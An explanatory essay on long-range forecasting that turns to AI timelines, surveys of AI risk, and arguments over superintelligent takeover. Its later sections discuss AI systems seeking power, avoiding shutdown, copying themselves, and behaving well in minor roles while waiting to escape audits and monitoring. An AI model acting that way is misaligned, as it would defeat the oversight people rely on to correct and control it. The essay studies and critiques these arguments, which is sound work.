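The variance of the forecast error levels off at about 37. Hitchcock's 95 percent range is about 9.8 units either side of the forecast at one step, 11.2 at two and 11.9 at ten, and it would still be almost exactly 11.9 at a thousand. Prediction stops getting harder beyond a certain point, but the distant future is never easier to predict than the next step.

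A distant outcome can be easier to predict than a near one when a change can't be reversed. Suppose a rare beetle has a 5 percent chance of going extinct each year. The chance that it is extinct passes 50 percent in the fourteenth year and reaches about 95 percent by year 60. Uncertainty about whether it is extinct therefore peaks around year 14 and then falls toward zero.

In the table, each of Hitchcock's steps is a year, and the random walk has shocks of the same size. The last two columns show *p*(1 − *p*), the uncertainty about whether the absorbing state has been entered, with the probability *p* in brackets. In the last column, there is a 30 percent chance that the state can't be reached.

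| Years ahead | Random walk, 95 percent range | Return to average, 95 percent range | 5 percent yearly chance | Same, but 30 percent chance the state is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±9.8 | ±9.8 | 0.05 (5 percent) | 0.03 (3.5 percent) |
| 10 | ±31 | ±11.9 | 0.24 (40 percent) | 0.20 (28 percent) |
| 14 | ±37 | ±11.9 | 0.25 (51 percent) | 0.23 (36 percent) |
| 60 | ±76 | ±11.9 | 0.04 (95 percent) | 0.22 (67 percent) |
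| 100 | ±98 | ±11.9 | 0.006 (99 percent) | 0.21 (70 percent) |

The 30 percent doubt makes little difference to a forecast for the next few years, but at year 60 it makes the uncertainty five times as large. The probability that the state has been entered can never rise above 70 percent, so the uncertainty never falls below 0.21. For the beetle, the doubt might be whether a hidden population lives somewhere safe. Forecasting a later date doesn't remove this doubt, because it is about what kind of world we live in.

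People who wait can learn more about whether the beetle can go extinct. If it were still alive after 60 years, they should raise the probability that it can't go extinct from 30 percent to about 90 percent.

Deciding which process describes a real subject is often the hardest part. In Tetlock's terms, Meliorists, who think some long-range forecasting is possible, expect stabilizing forces to create "pockets of predictability". One such force might be a balance of power that pulls countries back towards peace after each crisis. Radical Skeptics reply that once events have gone off course, nobody can tell whether stabilizing forces will pull them back or other forces will push them further away. Choosing the wrong process can make a forecaster far too confident, as it did with interest rates in Lunsford and West's study.

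### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom applies long-run reasoning to inventions. His technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide given physical laws and the materials available.

He compares the possible capabilities to a large box and research to sand poured into it. The first piles form where the sand is poured, but with enough sand the whole box fills up. Similarly, governments can decide which capabilities arrive first by funding some projects and neglecting others. But as scientists' instruments and general understanding improve, the neglected projects become easier, until even a small effort is enough to complete them. People may also reach the same capability by another route.

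Bostrom limits his claim to "important basic capabilities." The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry, extends the claim to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. That version is much harder to believe, since people may never bother to build useless devices such as a steam-powered toothbrush. Bostrom needs to claim only that people will find some way to do the important things. But he doesn't say exactly which capabilities count as important or basic, so a critic could reasonably ask him to list them before any arrive.

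Bostrom recommends forecasting possible inventions through what the engineer Eric Drexler called "theoretical applied science". Researchers use simulations and established physical laws to work out what a device could do, even if nobody can build it yet. They can't always tell whether a proposed device would work, but they don't have to guess which laboratory will build it or when.

The conjecture could be false even if research continues. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to produce, or people might be able to develop it but never do so.

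Bostrom doesn't think difficulty alone is a strong objection. If an invention needs a thousand feasible steps, their number is a reason to expect it later, but it doesn't imply that the invention will never arrive. A more serious obstacle would be a machine with a huge number of parts that all had to work the first time, because engineers couldn't test them separately or learn from failures. He argues that for humanity to stay near its present condition, such barriers would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and every other route out of it. This defends his broad prediction well, but it doesn't protect a prediction about one particular technology, which a single barrier might block.

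The conjecture also depends on research continuing, which Bostrom doesn't claim is inevitable. Extinction would end research. A decision to give up some kinds of research might also end it, but that decision would have to bind every country and every secret group for tens of thousands of years. If a worldwide ban had a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, it would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, but less than a 0.01 percent chance of lasting 10,000.

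A ban could last longer if it became harder to overturn with time. Bostrom accepts that a very stable political system, with much greater powers of surveillance than any government has had, might stop technology from advancing for a long time. Long-run forecasts of a capability therefore depend partly on politics, which he considers hard to predict.

More importantly, he concedes that the uses of a capability and their effects are often hard to predict, though the capability itself may be somewhat easier to foresee. People may use it in several ways or not at all, depending on the order in which inventions arrive, the laws and customs of the time, individual choices and luck.

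For example, a physicist in 1940 might have predicted that some country would eventually build an atomic bomb, but it would have been much harder to predict that the United States would use two in 1945 and that nobody would use another in combat before 2022. Forecasting such a disaster requires predicting both the weapon and its use, so the conjecture, even if true, supplies only part of the forecast.

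### How do we know the destination?

We can predict where the traveller will end up because we know her destination. History has no planned destination, and people have often been confident but wrong about where it was heading. Bostrom cites the economist Robert Heilbroner, who argued that until about the eighteenth century, almost everyone expected the material conditions of life to stay the same. A Roman farmer might have felt less sure about next year's harvest than about how people would plough in two thousand years. His doubts about the harvest would have been reasonable, but he would not have foreseen tractors.

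We can sometimes predict a distant outcome from a physical law or from the arithmetic of repeated chances, rather than by assuming that an old pattern will continue. The farmer had seen only oxen, but he had no argument that a better plough was impossible. By contrast, we have a good argument that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine.

Arguments from limits can still go wrong if people misjudge how close the limits are. For example, Bostrom says that Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* and the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* predicted economic collapse and mass starvation by the 1980s or 1990s. The Earth's resources are finite, but nobody could work out from that fact alone when shortages would become catastrophic.

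Sometimes we know the possible outcomes without knowing which one will happen. Suppose a civilization keeps rising and collapsing, with a 1 percent chance each year of going extinct and a 4 percent chance of becoming permanently stable. By year 60, there is about a 95 percent chance that one or the other has happened. The chance of extinction by then is about 19 percent, and it never rises above 20 percent. We could be nearly certain that the cycles would be over by then and still not know whether the civilization would survive, which is what people cared about most. More time would not help us answer that question, but better information about the yearly chances would.

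### Is a reliable prediction too vague to use?

Many predictions become more reliable with distance because they are very unspecific. Bostrom notes that unless the human species lasts forever, it will one day cease to exist. But he counts two very different outcomes as extinction. People might all die without successors, or they might gradually develop into something too different to count as *Homo sapiens*. Someone who wants to prevent the first might welcome the second, so knowing that one or the other will happen does not help her much.

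A vague prediction can still be useful if it distinguishes between outcomes that call for different decisions. A life insurance company can set its prices without knowing which customers will die next year. An engineer designing a reservoir to last a century needs to know roughly how much rain will fall in a typical decade, but not when each storm will come.

Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about nanotechnology, go further and argue that preparing for the future "obviously does not require accurate prediction". They would rather learn from experience, pay attention to the present and have institutions that adapt quickly. Bostrom replies that this advice also depends on predictions, though vague ones. Learning from experience helps only if old lessons will still apply, and someone has to predict which institutions will adapt well.

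### Knowing that something will happen, but not when

Even a precise prediction may leave the date very uncertain. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, structural engineers can't say exactly when a house will slide down a hill, but they can estimate how quickly the risk builds up from the slope, soil, foundations and storms. That estimate is enough to advise someone against buying the house, but not to tell the current owner when to evacuate.

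The beetle has about a 95 percent chance of going extinct by year 60, but the timing is uncertain. There is a 10 percent chance that it goes extinct within about two years and a 10 percent chance that it survives for more than about 45. A conservationist could therefore predict the extinction correctly but misjudge its date by decades.

Sceptics about technological forecasts often point to predicted dates that keep getting later. Bostrom gives an example in a footnote about the singularity, a proposed period of extremely rapid technological change that would transform human life. In 1965 I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the century. In 1993 Vernor Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and in 2005 Ray Kurzweil expected the singularity by 2045. Bostrom observes that the expected date had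 moved later by about a year every year.

Good and Vinge were certainly too optimistic about their dates, but even a perfect forecaster would keep moving the expected date back if an event had the same chance of happening every year. With a 5 percent yearly chance, the average wait is 20 years. If the event has not happened ten years later, the average wait is still 20 years, so the expected date has moved back by ten, even though the event will still almost certainly happen eventually.

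That defence assumes that the event is possible and that its yearly chance is constant. If the forecaster had started out 30 percent confident that it could never happen, 40 years without it should have raised her confidence to about 77 percent. But if researchers had built more and more of the necessary parts during those years, she might reasonably think that the event was possible and that its yearly chance had gone up.

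## Are the later effects of AI easier to foresee than the next few years?

Forecasts about AI can cover whether it will reach some level of capability, when, by what route, and how it will then affect people. Most forecasters expect very capable AI to arrive eventually. They disagree by decades about the date, and some of their short-range predictions have already proved wrong. They disagree even more about the effects, although some writers think the final outcome is easier to predict than anything before it.

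### Will very capable AI arrive?

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. The two groups gave very different chances of a catastrophe but similar forecasts of AI's capabilities. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The median worried participant gave 88 percent.

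The institute also runs a larger panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually good forecasting records. In spring 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
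- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists.

An answer of 80 or 90 percent is much less uncertain than an even chance, so these forecasters think they know a fair amount about whether AI will reach that point. Their confidence fits Bostrom's conjecture that people eventually obtain every important capability that physics allows. But nobody can fully score these forecasts for decades, and agreement among forecasters doesn't show that they predict accurately.

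The question's wording also matters, because panelists had to predict what other panelists will one day conclude. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its account of an earlier question after critics found an error involving this kind of framing.

### When?

Forecasters can give very different dates for what sounds like the same event. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When researchers were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. The date for tasks was also thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022.

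In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that an 80 percent chance, so their answers imply roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The date by which they give AGI a 50 percent chance is therefore later than 2050. This calculation is rough because it combines median answers to separate questions.

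The panel has also modestly raised its expectations. In 2025 and again in 2026, members rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Panel members also disagree a lot with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

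The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose members include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects much earlier dates. One milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

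By August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist before 2029. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, so a pause that delayed the milestone wouldn't prove them wrong.

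They changed their minds because of a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his position"), summarizes the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

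METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed, though it said this figure was very uncertain. If so, AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report leaves out the evidence for this.

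A simple model shows why such estimates can move a date by years. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described a way to forecast the Automated Coder from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

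Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. The table gives the date these estimates imply, and what happens when one of them changes.

| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
| Final uplift is 32, not 20 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
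| Doubling time is 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

A forecast of when AI will reach a given level can be off by a year or more if the estimate of its present level or growth rate is wrong. An error in the level it has to reach changes the date little, because fast growth soon makes up the difference. This is one way in which the level AI eventually reaches can be easier to predict than the date it gets there.

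In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks the change to earlier dates is in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also complains that forecasters shouldn't have needed METR's report to take seriously what AI companies had already been saying about their own progress.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. An AI could replace the researchers at one company long before it outperformed nearly every lawyer and accountant at a reasonable price. But AI Futures expects automated research to lead fairly quickly to AI that matches the best human experts at almost all cognitive work, and most of the institute's panel evidently does not expect this.

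### How have short-range forecasts done?

AI has often advanced faster than forecasters expected. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts in the field 8.6 percent.

A new AI model nearly reached the survey's year-end forecast for METR's time horizon while the survey was still open. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. On 20 April 2026, the record at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert on the institute's panel expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an Anthropic model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

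Mathematics may be an even more striking case. In 2025 the median expert on the panel gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of very hard problems. If the yearly chance were constant, it would be about 6 percent in the first year. In November 2026, thezvi's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis. It also says that Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof is sound, the forecast event happened about 14 years before 2040.

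The boldest forecasts are not always the best. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story that forecasts how AI might develop as well as when. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that AI was advancing at about 70 to 90 percent of the pace in the story. The group was assessing its own forecast, and it had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including its benchmark forecasts for mid-2025.

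Its assessment of the route was mixed. The story's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well. The story also put Chinese companies about six months behind the best American models, and one index measured the actual gap at about seven months. But the authors saw no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects, which happens in mid-2026 in the story. They also doubted that American companies had reached the level of security the story predicted. Their biggest numerical error was predicting a rise in public concern about AI, since one survey showed no rise.

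In November the group concluded from METR's report that AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of the story. The August conclusion combined several measures and the November one used a single measure, so the two don't contradict each other. But anyone who had adjusted their plans in August because events were running behind the story would have had reason to adjust them again.

Even the present effects of AI are hard to judge. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 programming tasks on software they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent. Even after finishing the work, they thought AI had cut the time by 20 percent, but they had taken 19 percent longer with it.

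METR's follow-up found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study that might forbid it. In internal surveys, Anthropic employees gave higher estimates of their own speed-up, with a median of 1.25 in autumn 2025 and an average of 4 in April 2026. AI Futures suspects that they overestimate the effect, as the developers in METR's first study did. A forecaster has to choose between these figures for "present uplift" in the table, and the choice can move the date by almost two years.

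Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests overstate AI's abilities because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than METR's chart implies. He reports that the length of tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* predicted. Naam's evidence and METR's can both be right, because AI might be improving quickly on tests and speeding up research at Anthropic while still failing at much of the long, messy work that people do.

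### Do people disagree about the outcome or its date?

The Forecasting Research Institute's project with the 22 forecasters was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It followed a larger tournament on existential risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in that tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views.

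The new project gave participants more time on a single subject. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median worried participant spent 31. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The worried participants were all experts, whom the organizers found through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

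The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 percent to 20 percent during the project, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. Some of the worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI, rather than because of anything the sceptics had said.

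The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap. Correctly predicting AI's abilities in 2030 will therefore not settle what AI will do by 2100.

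The two sides came closer together when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the death of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The table shows each group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause at least one of these.

| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35 percent | 7.6 percent |
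| 2100 to 2200 | 3 percent | 12 percent |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1 percent | 20 percent |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40 percent | 30 percent |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30 percent because they are medians of separate answers, which needn't add up to the overall median. Even so, the worried group expected nearly all the danger to come before 2100, whereas the sceptics expected most of it to come later. The worried group's median year for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

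So the disagreement is partly about timing. The sceptics gave reasons why even very capable AI might take centuries to gain power. It might be slow to acquire physical skills, people might still be needed for many important tasks, and society might choose not to use it widely. One sceptic said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd century or later. Someone who dismisses AI risk because of the sceptics' 0.12 percent may be overlooking the 30 percent chance that the same people gave a serious AI disaster over a thousand years.

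But much of the apparent agreement comes from changing the outcome being forecast. The worried group's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 167 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of harms, it was less than five times as high by 2100 and 1.3 times as high over a thousand years. The thousand-year figures don't separate extinction from widespread misery, so the two groups might still disagree sharply about whether AI will ever kill everyone. The worried group gave a 12 percent chance that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02 percent. The sceptics were more pessimistic about human misuse of AI causing a large drop in wellbeing, giving it a 4 percent chance against the worried group's 2 percent.

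The forecasters also disagreed about what a major economic change would imply. The organizers asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070, and how the answer would affect the chance of an existential catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took explosive growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. In a pilot survey with the institute, METR (2025) reported a similar split over whether automated AI research would transform the economy.

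Participants admitted they had little confidence in their forecasts for the distant future. There were also only 22 of them, and the organizers chose them because they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the results in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle that describes the project as "exploring the limits" of this method.

### Is the outcome an easier prediction than the path?

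Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the later effects are easier to foresee. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They don't claim to know when this will happen, which company will be responsible or how the AI will kill people. They present their detailed story of an AI takeover as an illustration, not a forecast. An ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can say where each of its molecules will go. Similarly, an amateur who plays chess against the best computer program can't predict its moves but can be almost certain of losing.

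The chess comparison works because we know the program's goal is to win. If its goal were to let beginners win, its skill would make their victory almost certain. To predict the outcome of building a superintelligence, we need to know that its goals will be incompatible with human survival and that people won't be able to stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two main reasons to think it would. First, engineers train an AI by rewarding good performance rather than writing its goals line by line, and this can produce strange goals that happened to work well during training. Second, almost any strange goal would be easier to achieve with more matter, energy and computing power. People use those things too, and they might switch the AI off.

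The second reason relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that many of the same intermediate goals are useful for achieving very different final goals. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes would both benefit from having more computers and staying switched on. If this is right, we can predict that an AI will seek power without knowing its final goal, just as we can predict that a chess program will protect its king without knowing its plan.

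Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes this step. He points out that people who use the idea often run together three different claims:

1. Power would help many kinds of agent achieve their goals.
2. Many kinds of agent will therefore pursue power.
3. Many kinds of agent will pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

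Only the last claim is strong enough to predict a catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI with several goals might similarly want more computers without being willing to harm anyone to get them.

Defenders of the strong claim often reply that AI systems already learn the wrong goals. In one experiment, an AI trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys, so when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts such examples but thinks they involve very simple systems and fairly small errors. Modern language models understand a great deal about what people want. When he asked one of them, GPT-4o, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster,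 it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is weak evidence about how a more powerful AI would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to understand human morality but not care about it, so they would expect it to give the right answer too. Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us.

His criticism of the mathematical case for power-seeking is stronger. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem by counting possible goals. In a simplified version, an AI must choose one of four states and stay there forever, and one of the four is being switched off. Each possible goal assigns the same four different rewards to the states in a different order. Being switched off gets the highest reward under only a quarter of these goals, so under most of them the AI does better by staying on.

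Thorstad replies by changing the number of harmless states. He replaces the "off" state with a region called Dreamland, where the AI can do 97 harmless things, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. The highest reward now falls in Dreamland in 97 percent of the shuffles, so by the same reasoning most AI systems would go there and never trouble us again. If a defender answers that a sensible AI would regard all 97 activities as much the same, then we can't predict what an AI will want by counting states, and the original argument fails too.

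He adds that training doesn't shuffle an AI's goals at random. He could commit many crimes against an old lady who needs help crossing the road, and there is only one way to help her, but the number of possible crimes doesn't make him likely to attack her. This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It doesn't show that training will give AI systems good goals, and Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments for catastrophe haven't established their conclusion.

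Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely more on a different premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades to spread because companies, laws and habits change slowly. They distinguish capability from power. A system can be very good at solving problems without the money, access or authority to affect much, and people decide how much of these to give it. They expect companies to test AI in minor roles before trusting it with important ones, and to limit it with audits, monitoring and restricted access. They think an AI with judgment poor enough to wreck the world in pursuit of a trivial goal would fail at smaller jobs first.

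Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against an AI that fails openly. An AI that behaved well in minor roles because it was waiting for a better opportunity would pass the tests. METR's findings at Anthropic also raise a difficulty for the argument, because AI can speed up AI research inside one company before the rest of the economy adopts it. But Naam's evidence about the difficulty of real work suggests that even AI companies face some of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

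The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the case for catastrophe in six steps, and Thorstad uses a version of them. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building agents with the right goals will be much harder than building ones with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people.
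5. They will end up disempowering all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

If someone gives each of the six steps a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is 53 percent. At 80 percent for each step, it is 26 percent. On this approach, the outcome can't be more likely than the least likely step. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project tended to distrust long theoretical arguments for this sort of reason.

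Yudkowsky has long objected to multiplying probabilities like this, because people forget that an event can come about in more than one way. If one company decides not to build a superintelligence, another may build one, and if one attempt at a takeover fails, a later one may succeed. This is a good reason not to make a forecast of disaster depend on a particular company, date or method of attack, but it gives much less support to the claim that Thorstad disputes. If training usually gives AI systems goals that leave room for people, more companies and more attempts make it more likely that one of them will go wrong, but they don't make disaster the normal result of building a superintelligence.

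## Is there less reason to act now on a later AI risk?

There is less reason to act now on a later risk if work done today would achieve less than the same work done later. To know this, we have to predict how an action would affect a harm, which is a different problem from predicting the harm itself. People who live below a volcano may be sure it will erupt within a few centuries and still not know what to do about it this year.

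For example, in 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, and he came within 2 degrees Celsius of the right answer. But he thought that warming would be good for people. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013) discusses how people acting on his forecast would have burned more coal and oil to help humanity, and would have done more harm than good.

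### Can anyone steer an event decades away?

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, had asked Jonah Sinick to look for historical evidence. They started from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's question of how anyone could act on worries about unfriendly AI while knowing so little about AI. Muehlhauser wanted to test a strong version of this objection, that it is "very hard to nudge specific distant events in a positive direction" with targeted actions today. Such actions might have no lasting effect, miss their target or backfire. If so, it would be better to improve people's general ability to handle crises than to work on the mathematics of safe AI.

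Aaronson's objection depended on when he expected AI to arrive. He thought it was several centuries away, and he told Muehlhauser that his priorities would almost certainly change if he gave significant weight to AI arriving within a few decades.

The historical cases were mostly discouraging:

- The physicist Leo Szilard kept his patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret from the Nazis. Sinick thought this showed little foresight about distant events, since the Nazis were already dangerous.
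- In 1975 a report by Norman Rasmussen estimated that nuclear plants would have one accident with core damage per 20,000 years of operation. The accident at Three Mile Island came after about 500 years. If the estimate had been right, the chance of an accident that early would have been only 2.5 percent, although the report had studied other types of reactor.
- China's one-child policy had effects that Sinick could not add up to a clear gain or loss. Births had already fallen from 5.9 per woman in 1970 to 2.63 in 1980, when the policy was just beginning.
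- The mathematician Norbert Wiener expected automation to cause an economic crisis far worse than the Great Depression, and lobbied trade unions to resist it. Sinick thought Wiener had overlooked how markets adjust.

Sinick also changed his mind about *The Limits to Growth*. At first he dismissed it because its authors were young and seemed to have forgotten that people can replace scarce resources with others. Then he read it and found that it discussed substitution at length. Its main claim was that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially. This is much milder than the claim Bostrom attributes to it, that society would collapse by the 1980s or 1990s. The book made no policy recommendations, so it can't show whether early action works.

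This is weak evidence for a general rule. Only Szilard, Wiener and the Chinese government were trying to change anything, and the danger that concerned Szilard was not far off. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) presented the results as initial findings from a few cases and asked readers for suggestions.

Muehlhauser had also suggested looking at plans to deflect asteroids, but Sinick never investigated them. They would have been a more encouraging case. NASA began its Spaceguard Survey in 1996. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) reports that by 2012 the survey had cost $71 million and tracked more than 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Much of this work will stay useful because orbits change slowly and predictably. AI systems change much faster, so early work on them is more likely to be wasted.

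### What later people will have

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord calls the main reason to wait "nearsightedness". A researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may then learn that another risk was more serious, that a different part of AI was the dangerous one, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. Someone who starts later can avoid these mistakes and use better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

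Later people may also have more money. Invested funds that earn a few percent a year after inflation can buy twice as much work in two or three decades. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) suggest a fund that would save its money until a good opportunity arose to shape the long-term future. They say one such opportunity would be the period before advanced AI comes into wide use.

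But the money may not be there when people need it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimates that effective altruism funding grew by about 37 percent a year from 2015 to 2021. That growth might look like a strong reason to leave the work to richer successors, but one of the important funders the paper names, the FTX Foundation, depended on the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, which went bankrupt in November 2022.

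A fund's managers also have to recognize when to spend. If Kokotajlo and his colleagues are right to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, managers who were waiting for a clear ten-year warning have already missed it.

### What has to start early

Some kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. Ord lists four:

1. Changing course, because a mistaken plan wastes more effort the longer people follow it.
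2. Lasting improvements in skill or organization, because people then have more years to use them.
3. Growth, such as recruiting. Ord thinks an hour of early recruiting could very well produce a hundred hours of work later.
4. Work with many stages that people can't do at the same time, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth.

Ord is least sure about the fourth. The business examples he knows suggest a head start of a couple of years at most. Institutions may need longer. Before inspectors can enter the world's data centres, for instance, governments have to negotiate and ratify a treaty, train the inspectors and agree on what they should look for. Adding more diplomats would not speed this up proportionally.

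For these reasons, Ord recommended in 2014 spending the next decade mainly on recruiting, training and choosing a direction, and doing more of the specific research in the decades after that. Surveys of experts at the time suggested that human-level AI was about 25 to 35 years away. The first decade ended in 2024, so even on his original dates the balance should now be moving towards specific research. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody can know when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan a range of work to suit several possible dates.

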